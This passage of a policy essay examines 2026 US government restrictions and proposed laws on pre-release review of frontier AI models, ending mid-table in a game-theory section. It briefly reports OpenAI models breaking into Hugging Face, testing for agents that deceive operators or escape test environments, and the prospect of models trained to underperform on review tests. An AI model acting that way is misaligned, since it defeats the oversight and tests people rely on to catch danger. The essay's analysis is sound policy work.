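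The safeguards also create a privacy problem. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days so it can investigate jailbreaks. This may help stop attackers, but a hospital that sends patient records through the model would have to trust Anthropic with them for longer. Reviewers who considered only hacking could approve this arrangement without considering whether a hospital should accept it.

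### OpenAI's limited launch

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. It called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release. By contrast, Anthropic's models were already in use when the letter arrived.

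OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave about 20 companies access to the three versions of GPT-5.6, named Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI described the process to Roytburg and Nolan as sharing names and receiving feedback. The company had been showing the model to officials for about a month and knew it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

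Sol was OpenAI's strongest model for cybersecurity at the time. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below the "Critical" level, which it later could not rule out for GPT-6 Astra. The company admitted that such thresholds can't capture every way someone might use the model or combine it with other tools, and gave this as one reason for its phased release and stronger safeguards.

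The limits on the two smaller versions are harder to explain. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5, an earlier model, at half the price. Terra and Luna improved on a hacking benchmark when OpenAI let them reason for longer, so officials may have wanted to check them too. Without a published threshold, nobody outside the process could tell whether either model would have counted as a covered frontier model.

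CAISI then tested the models, and the administration cleared a broad launch on 7 July, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). OpenAI set the public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

| Model | Government's method | Restriction began | Access widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Export licence requirement | 12 June | 26 June, for more than 100 US institutions |
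| Fable 5 | Export licence requirement | 12 June | 1 July, for users worldwide |
| GPT-5.6 | Request to the developer | 26 June | 9 July, for the public |

Both delays were far shorter than an FDA device review or a typical Chinese filing, but they still caused problems. Defenders of critical infrastructure lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, along with all its other users. Foreign customers did not know when the US government would restore their access, which made the delay harder to plan around. Semafor reports that European officials were frustrated at being dependent on US decisions.

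### The framework the White House kept private

OpenAI called its limited preview a short-term step while the government designed the framework that the executive order required. On 3 August the White House said it had met the deadline, but would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went over it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Officials planned to give the details only to companies that took part, as Forlini (2026) and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported.

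Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from people who attended those briefings. They told Axios that the framework covers a model only if it is closed, has state-of-the-art abilities and poses a risk to national security. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) adds that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". A developer whose model is slightly weaker than the best available might not know whether to submit it.

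The definition excludes open models, though the order itself does not. This may make little difference at first, because open-weight models still trailed closed ones in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, so few would be state-of-the-art. But if a developer built an open-weight model with the most advanced hacking ability, it could publish the weights without a review under the framework. Staged access is possible for such a model too, because its developer could show it to officials and trusted partners first. The exclusion therefore seems to be more a policy choice than a technical necessity. The White House may want to spare American open-source developers a burden that their Chinese rivals would not share.

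Keeping the framework private could also reduce participation. Semafor reports industry concerns that companies left out of the briefings might not volunteer because they don't know what they would be agreeing to. Open-source developers were among those largely left out, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Large developers can adjust a model to the rules while still building it, whereas a smaller company might learn of a problem only when it is ready to launch.

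Officials have a good reason to keep parts of the framework secret. If they published the benchmark, developers could train models to do badly on its tests while keeping the same abilities, and foreign governments could learn which attacks worry the NSA most. This doesn't justify hiding the procedure. Without revealing any tests, the White House could publish who may apply, how long a review takes, how it chooses trusted partners and how a developer can challenge a decision.

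On 8 September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to release the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Democrats in Congress were still asking for answers in early October (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). The framework remained unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what the public still didn't know, including which models it covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect the UK AI Security Institute, which helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. If American developers could no longer give the institute early access, the US government would also lose a second opinion from one of the most experienced testers in the field.

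### A voluntary review or licensing without a statute

The administration points out that the order creates no licensing requirement and that participation is voluntary. It defends the June restrictions as necessary for national security. According to DW, US officials are concerned that models that are good at finding flaws could help the military or intelligence services of countries such as Russia and China. Benno Kass, a Commerce Department spokesman, also stressed that the department had quickly resolved enough of its concerns about Mythos 5 to restore some access within two weeks.

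The administration's best argument is that it needed to act quickly. Congress had not created a procedure for blocking a dangerous model, and writing one could take years. If officials believed that a model already in public use could help attackers break into hospitals or power companies, it would be unreasonable to expect them to wait for a new law. Just Security suggests that without broader safety rules, the department may have had no option but to send private letters to individual companies.

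Still, urgency can justify a temporary order better than it can keeping the reasons secret. Once it had dealt with the immediate danger, the department could have published its findings and the standard it had applied. Mayer Brown describes a more open way to use the same export laws, in which the department would identify the technical features that worry it and publish a control covering any model that has them. Developers would then know roughly where the limit was, though the legal doubts about treating remote access as an export would remain.

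Critics with very different politics have objected to the arrangement. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI, described it as an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger regulation of advanced AI, objected that a rulebook meant to protect the public can't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Nolan (2026) quotes both groups. Senate Democrats complained of "unpredictable" governance (Gioino, 2026).

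These critics all object to the secrecy, but they would probably want different replacements for the current process. Thierer also objects to the burden, so publishing the rules would answer only part of his complaint. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants rules that the government can enforce. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wants to put in charge a civilian agency whose work people can see and question.

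How voluntary the review is depends on what happens to a developer that refuses. Anthropic declined to pause its models and received an export control order. Two weeks later, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed. OpenAI described its decision as voluntary, and it may have thought the request reasonable. But its main rival had just lost access to its best models, so OpenAI had good reason to expect trouble if it refused. China's rules call for a filing that amounts to approval in practice. The American framework could come to work similarly if developers believe the government will punish those who stay out.

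### The danger of favouritism

A government that chooses which companies get a model first can give them a commercial advantage. If two security firms compete for the same hospitals and only one is on the list of trusted partners, that firm can spend a few weeks finding flaws its rival would miss. The government may have picked the first firm because it protects more hospitals or because its owner supports the president, and without published criteria the other firm can't tell which. Roytburg and Nolan report that critics also worry that developers would have no legal recourse if the government treated them unfairly.

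Anthropic had particular reason to suspect unfair treatment. In February the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk during a dispute over how the military could use its models. Fortune (2026) reported that a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled on 27 August that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. Fortune expected the government to contest the ruling. That case concerned a different department, so it doesn't prove that the Commerce Department had the same motive in June. The administration also restricted an OpenAI model over similar concerns, which is some evidence against the suspicion.

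OpenAI did get gentler treatment, but there are innocent explanations. GPT-5.6 had not launched, so officials could limit access without taking it away from anyone, and OpenAI cooperated. Outsiders could not judge whether the government treated the two companies equally, because it had not published how their models performed on the same tests or what result it required.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI accept

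Neither company rejects government review altogether, but Anthropic accepts more government power than OpenAI does. On the day of the shutdown, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It objected to the June order because it thought the order did not meet that standard. After access returned, it called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

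OpenAI agreed to show its models to officials before release and, for a short time, to limit access to partners the government had approved. It rejected this kind of control over access as a "long-term default", saying it keeps the best tools from ordinary users, businesses and people defending computer systems. It wanted a repeatable process for future launches. In its statement, OpenAI did not call for a law or say whether officials should have the final decision.

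Both positions fit the companies' interests. Clear rules would let them plan launches, and a large developer can afford a review more easily than a small one. Predictable rules could still be a good idea, and smaller developers, who were mostly absent from the August briefings, probably need them even more.

### Gaps in the voluntary review

In July, before the framework was finished, the Congressional Research Service listed several possible gaps in it. A major developer might refuse to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks.

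The government has not published a list of participants, so the public can't tell who has refused. The reported exclusion of open models suggests that the criteria are narrow. Thirty days include about 21 working days, as long as some of the longer outside evaluations of frontier models. That could be enough if evaluators get deep access from the first day, but too little if they spend half of it arranging accounts. Even with more time, evaluators would not find everything. Amazon's report reached the government within three days of Fable's launch, even though others had tested the model for many weeks.

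Storing details of the most advanced models in federal systems could also make those systems a target for attackers. The order requires protections against leaks and insiders, but deeper access for reviewers means more information to steal. Companies that take part may face more probing questions about a model's design, training data and test results, and some might decline to join for that reason alone.

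The order also provides no new money and leaves unclear which agencies should do much of the technical work. CAISI tested both Fable's safeguards and GPT-5.6, but the order does not name it and gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role in section 3. If the NSA sets the threshold while CAISI does much of the testing, the two will have to agree on what a result means, and developers will need to know which of them to ask. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider whether to keep the system voluntary or require testing before release, and how the forced suspension of Anthropic's models might affect other companies' willingness to cooperate.

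## US state laws and the bills before Congress

While Congress debated whether to require tests before release, three states passed laws on frontier AI. None of these laws lets an official hold back a model's release. Several bills in Congress would give the federal government that power, but Congress had passed none by early December 2026. Any still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

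### What the three states require

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) came first, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026. New York followed with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315. All three laws put most of their duties on "large frontier developers". New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a large developer as one whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York took the revenue threshold from California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois borrowed many of its core duties from both states, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

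A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. New York defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The framework must also describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from theft and tampering by insiders or outsiders. The RAISE Act doesn't require developers to explain how a product protects its users' data, so a developer could comply and still sell an assistant with a flaw like EchoLeak.

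| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Due by release | Report on the model | Report on the model | Report on the model |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Civil penalties, with a separate limit for later violations |

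The report on a new model is the only requirement a developer must meet by release. In New York, the developer may publish it on launch day, and nobody has to read it first. But "deploying" a model includes giving it to outside partners to use, so a limited preview like that of Mythos 5 would require a report. Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This at least covers models that a review at launch would miss.

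New York also bars a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement contains only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so the requirement isn't really a licence. The penalty for not filing one is $1,000 a day.

The other penalties are small for companies of this size. New York's fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of what the state originally planned. A developer can also be fined for breaking its own framework. This makes its voluntary promises legally binding, but it also gives its lawyers a reason to keep them vague, and many frameworks were already full of phrases like "may consider".

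The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument against writing particular tests into a statute, but a weaker defence of New York's reporting rule. That rule requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but counts the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights, the developer might therefore not have to report the theft until someone was injured or killed.

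Illinois went further than the other two states by requiring annual audits by an independent third party. The bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard in practice, because developers of the most advanced models will operate in those states anyway.

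### The two House bills

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the bill would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish frameworks, and would set penalties of up to $1 million a day. It would also override state laws on AI development for three years. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that this would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling.

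In July the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) gives its number as H.R. 9925 and says the House referred it to two committees. The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each higher tier also has the duties of the one below.

| Tier | Which developers | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report by each release; incident reports within 72 hours |
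| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | A published framework, an annual audit and registration |
| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

The federal bill would count a start-up as large if it earned only $100 million over three years but spent $2 billion on AI development, while the states' revenue test would not. But a company with $600 million in annual revenue that spent $900 million on AI over three years would count as large in New York and not under the federal bill.

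The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is stricter than the state laws in some ways. Developers would have to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, even if no one was hurt, and any loss of control of a model. A Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which could make developers' promises less vague. A developer that redacted a published report would have to send the official an unredacted copy. Penalties would run up to $1 million for each day a violation continues. Publishing the weights of a model previously available only as a service would require a new report.

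The bill would also stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the same areas, with no expiry date. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause covers laws already in force, but *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) says it targets laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general could still sue under the federal rules.

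One practical objection is that the bill gives this work to an office that doesn't exist. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line among the definitions establishes the under secretary who would write the rules and license the verifiers. In August, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, another sponsor, wanted to add language on containing models and get a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

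### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would not require a model to pass a review before release, but section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model at any stage, including development and internal use, if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last 45 days. A final order would need written findings and could last 90 days, renewable only with new findings. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

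This is a clear improvement on the letter that took Fable 5 offline in June. The Secretary would have to describe the source of the risk and state what would end the order. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to hand over the information behind the order and show that the evidence supported it.

Still, 45 days is long compared with the 19 that Fable 5 was offline. A developer could not ask a court to lift a provisional order on the ground that the Secretary had misjudged the evidence. It would have to wait for a final order, and if the provisional order lapsed without one, a judge might never consider whether the evidence had justified it. The threshold of imminent catastrophic risk is also less demanding than it sounds, because the risk need only be "present or impending" and the bill doesn't say how likely the catastrophe has to be.

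Section 8 would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would not clearly rule out another letter like June's, which the Commerce Department based partly on the danger that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the models. The department could argue that this danger is a separate reason from imminent catastrophic risk.

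A separate House bill, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in emergencies such as a loss of control, and that developers who refused could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. Neither bill could do much about an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. An order under section 8 would bind the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act with them, but not most people who have a copy.

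### Senate proposals to block a release

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that comes closer to an approval regime. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report, says developers would have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of certain unsafe models. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. By mid-September, the senators had not published any text and were still discussing how much power the government would have and who would run the tests.

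The law's strength will depend largely on those two details. If officials had to test every advanced model before launch, the law would work like the FDA's approval process for medical devices. If they could act only when they learned of a danger, most models would launch without a government review.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and forbid anyone to deploy a model trained with more than 10^26 operations without taking part. Developers would have to hand over material such as code and weights on request, and violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The bill requires developers to take part but doesn't say that their models must pass. A developer that cooperated fully could apparently still release a model with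 alarming test results, unless Congress later adopted the permanent oversight system that the department would have to propose.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework in October that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology set standards for frontier models, including open-source ones. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes "continuous" testing by the government and outside groups, with independent audits to confirm compliance. The framework has no legislative text and leaves enforcement to be decided later.

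### Who would do the reviewing

There is a good case for giving private reviewers some of this work. Governments struggle to hire enough specialists, as the EU's 36-person evaluation unit shows, and a private auditor has less power than a minister to punish a company for its politics. One of Cantwell's aides suggested a sensible division, in which officials with national security expertise would test whether a model can help design a nuclear or biological weapon, and outside groups would test whether agents deceive their operators or escape their test environments.

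What an auditor checks matters at least as much as who the auditor is. The FRONTIER Act's annual audit examines whether a developer follows its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. The licensed verifier for very large developers has the harder job of judging whether the company has reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh it. Competent verifiers could disagree about that even if they agreed on every test result.

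The verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. It would have seven days to report that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, and 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary.

The developer would still choose and pay the verifier, an arrangement that critics of Common Criteria dislike. For the annual audit, the bill forbids payments that depend on the result and bars either side from having a financial interest in the other. Verifiers would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and could lose their licence if they missed serious failures. They would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. This immunity may persuade more organisations to take the work, but it would make the threat of losing their licence their main reason to be careful.

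The bill would also take time to have any effect. The government would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Once the first suitable verifier got its licence, developers would have at least a year to hire one. If officials used all 180 days, assessments might not begin until a year and a half after the bill became law.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have already given outside evaluators access. Anthropic announced in October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff had access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes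 independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

The limits on publication are partly reasonable, because a report that explained how to defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers. But a delayed finding can be useless to customers if the model launches first, and readers can't tell how important the redacted material is.

The FRONTIER Act would give officials the unredacted assessments of very large developers and let them review redactions that seem too broad. It would also give verifiers a legal right of access. Current evaluators depend on the companies' consent, so a developer could avoid an embarrassing report by declining to renew the arrangement.

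### Whether weights and code are protected speech

A law that required approval before release would almost certainly be challenged in court. Under the First Amendment, courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders that stop speech before it happens. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The exceptions are narrow. *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) suggested, for example, that the government could stop someone from publishing the sailing dates of troop ships in wartime.

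A developer would first have to show that releasing a model is speech. The closest precedents concern computer code. In the 1990s the government required a licence to export encryption software, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued because he wanted to publish his code. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) an appeals panel ruled that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, noting that programmers use source code to exchange ideas. The court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before they did. Another appeals court agreed in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is protected.

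The government may still be able to regulate what code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld a ban on posting it because the law targeted what the program did. Under that approach, a restriction must serve a substantial public interest and not burden much more speech than necessary.

Model weights fit the *Corley* approach better than the *Bernstein* one, because people don't read billions of numbers to learn what their author thinks. But researchers do study weights, and publishing them is a way to share scientific work, so the developer of an open-weight model has a stronger First Amendment claim than a company selling access to a closed one. This is awkward for supporters of review, because developers can't recall open weights once they are published.

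A company selling access could argue instead that the model's answers are speech and that its users have a right to receive them. Courts haven't settled this. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech at that early stage of the case.

A rule limited to hacking ability and weapons would therefore have a reasonable chance of surviving, but a rule like China's, which tests a model's answers about politics, would have almost none.

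Procedure would matter too. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to go to court quickly and prove that a film was unprotected. *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) was more lenient towards permits that don't depend on what people say, but still required clear standards and effective access to a court. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would probably fail the *Freedman* test, since the developer has to sue and may wait 45 days to do so. It might pass the *Thomas* test. Congress could reduce the risk by letting a judge review provisional orders within days.

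Even the laws that only require disclosure could face a legal challenge. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories of content such as hate speech, because the requirement forced companies to take positions on controversial subjects. A developer might make the same argument against having to publish its views on catastrophic risk. The state could answer that test results and security practices are facts about a product, like those on a safety label.

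### How clearly Congress has to speak

Congress can't give its lawmaking power to an agency, but it can let an agency fill in the details if the statute gives it an "intelligible principle" to follow. Courts rarely strike down a law on this ground, and in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) the Supreme Court upheld a broad grant of power over telephone subsidies. The FRONTIER Act's instruction to weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risks would probably meet this standard.

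An agency that relies on an old or vague statute is more open to legal challenge. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required agencies to have clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have also decided for themselves what an unclear statute means instead of deferring to the agency. A general licensing system for frontier models based on the 2018 export control law would be vulnerable under both rulings because that law doesn't mention AI models.

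If Congress wants officials to be able to stop a release, it has to write that power into the statute and specify when it applies. Section 8 does this for emergencies. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill clearly lets the government stop a release if the developer refuses testing. But if the Department of Energy tried to block a model because of its test results, the developer could argue that Congress never gave the department that power.

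Private verifiers raise a related question, because courts are wary of letting private organisations govern their competitors or neighbours. In *Consumers' Research*, the Court accepted that a private company helped run the subsidy fund because the agency kept the final decision. The FRONTIER Act similarly lets a verifier tell the Secretary that a model is dangerous, but only the Secretary can order the developer to stop.

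## Competitive pressure against mandatory review

Many opponents of mandatory review worry more about competition than about whether officials have clear legal power to stop a release, which Congress could give them. A developer that waits for a review may lose customers to one that doesn't. A government that makes its own developers wait may help developers in other countries. Small companies may also be unable to afford a review that a large company can.

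### Shorter tests and conditional promises

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days (Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). Testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and one of them called this "reckless" (City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the tests (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025).

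Competition with Google, Meta and xAI is the obvious explanation, but it may not be the only one. Four days later, OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and was building automated tests to keep up. Automated tests can replace some slow human work, but they are less useful against dangers that nobody has written a test for.

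The developers' own safety policies are more direct evidence. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done and conclude that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. The clause dates from April 2025. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but it was still judging models under it on 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra*.

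The clause has some logic, because if attackers can already use one poorly protected model, a second adds less danger than the first did. But if several developers reasoned this way and the first one later repaired its safeguards, attackers could switch to the others' models. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could lower standards across the industry over time.

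In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training a model if it could not show that the model would be safe. An executive told TIME that making such promises alone made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, describes a collective action problem in which the least careful companies would set the pace if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards.

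Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations, but only if the model is very advanced, roughly one that could take over the company's own AI research. It will delay such a model if the company has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. The policy makes no firm promise for the case that worries people most, when a careless rival is close behind, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

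Developers don't always put speed first. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for OpenAI's latest models, and says the company had put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. OpenAI was also using about 20% as much computing power for monitoring as the monitored models used. It accepted the delays and extra computing without a law requiring them, but only after its models had broken into Hugging Face. With a review before the first dangerous test, it would have been asked to accept some of them earlier.

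### Two developers and a penalty

A simple game shows why two developers might both skip a review even though both would prefer that neither did. The figures are invented and in millions of dollars. Developers A and B each expect to earn 100 from a new model. Review costs a developer 10. If only one skips it, that developer launches first and takes 30 in sales from the other. Each unreviewed model also costs both companies 15 in expected losses, because a serious incident would make customers distrust the whole industry.

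| | B reviews | B skips review |
|---|---|---|
| A reviews | A earns 90, B earns 90 | A earns 45, B earns 115 |
| A skips review | A earns 115, B earns 45 | A earns 70, B earns 70 |

If B reviews, A earns 115 by skipping and 90 by reviewing. If B skips, A earns 70 by skipping and 45 by reviewing. Skipping therefore earns A 25 more whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both skip and earn 70 each, although each would have earned 90 if both had reviewed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

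Now suppose a law requires review, and a developer that skips it has a 50% chance of being caught and fined 60. The expected penalty is 30, which is more than the 25 it gains by skipping. If B reviews, A expects 85 from skipping, less than the 90 it earns by reviewing. If B skips, A expects 40 from skipping and 45 from reviewing. Both developers therefore review, and both are better off than without the law. A maximum fine of $1 million, like California's, would not change either developer's choice in this example, even if officials caught every violation.

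The result depends on how much a developer loses from releasing its own unreviewed model. If that loss were 45 instead of 15, each developer would choose review even if no law required it. Strong liability rules might raise the loss enough, at least for a company rich enough to pay damages.

Real developers also release models repeatedly, so each can respond to what the others did last time. A developer's promise to be careful as long as its rivals are can therefore help keep all of them careful. Anthropic presents its conditional commitments partly as a promise of this kind. But such a promise works only if each company can see what the others are doing, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack enough information to tell. An independent reviewer that reported on every developer could supply that information.

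### Whether developers can agree without a law

The two developers could also agree to review their models, but competition law may make this difficult. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together and improve safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. On 18 September four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four companies in a federal court in California.

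The plaintiffs say the companies made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of paid subscriptions, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. As further evidence, they cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. According to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

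The plaintiffs may struggle to prove that four executives who publicly supported an idea had agreed to do anything. A signed agreement not to launch anything before an outside review would be easier to challenge, because it would delay products that customers want. Good intentions might not be a valid defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

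Companies would probably run less risk if they shared test methods and each decided separately when to launch. But each would still gain by launching early, as in the game above. Amodei saw this difficulty and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI could start without an exemption or a law. President Trump rejected the industry's calls for regulation, so a waiver seems unlikely soon.

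A statute would avoid most of this problem, because companies that separately obey the same law haven't made an agreement with each other. The plaintiffs' position is compatible with a statute. Many of the companies' employees also want government action, and in the July statement they asked the government to support a worldwide effort to slow automated AI development.

### The order Trump declined to sign

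Governments face a similar choice. On 21 May 2026 Trump was due to sign an executive order on advanced AI, but he rejected the draft a few hours before the ceremony. He said the United States was leading China and he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", according to *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026). The lobbying firm BGR adds that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had reportedly raised concerns.

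The order he signed on 2 June cut the maximum period of government access from 90 days to 30. Some people in the industry had wanted 14. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had won a delay but little else, because the two versions were "practically the same document". Developers still feared that a voluntary system would become mandatory.

The newsletter binarybreakaway describes a bigger change. Press reports had described the May draft as a plan to "vet the national security risks" of new models, while the signed order doesn't mention vetting. BGR's account is probably more reliable because it compared the two texts, and it found only two notable differences, the shorter period and a larger role for the commerce secretary. Either way, the White House weakened a review that was already voluntary for developers, and the president cited competition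 with China as his reason for rejecting the first draft.

The risk consultancy RANE warned that limiting American releases and exports could slow innovation and help Chinese companies win foreign customers. The delays in June and July are weak evidence of slower innovation, since OpenAI's public launch came only 13 days after its preview. The concern about foreign customers is more persuasive, because a bank in Toronto that lost Fable 5 overnight might reasonably want a model that no government can switch off.

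### When a third developer doesn't review

Suppose a third developer, C, joins the invented game from a country where the law doesn't apply. The same assumptions hold, except that a developer that launches early now takes 30 from each rival still in review.

| Outcome | A and B earn | C earns |
|---|---|---|
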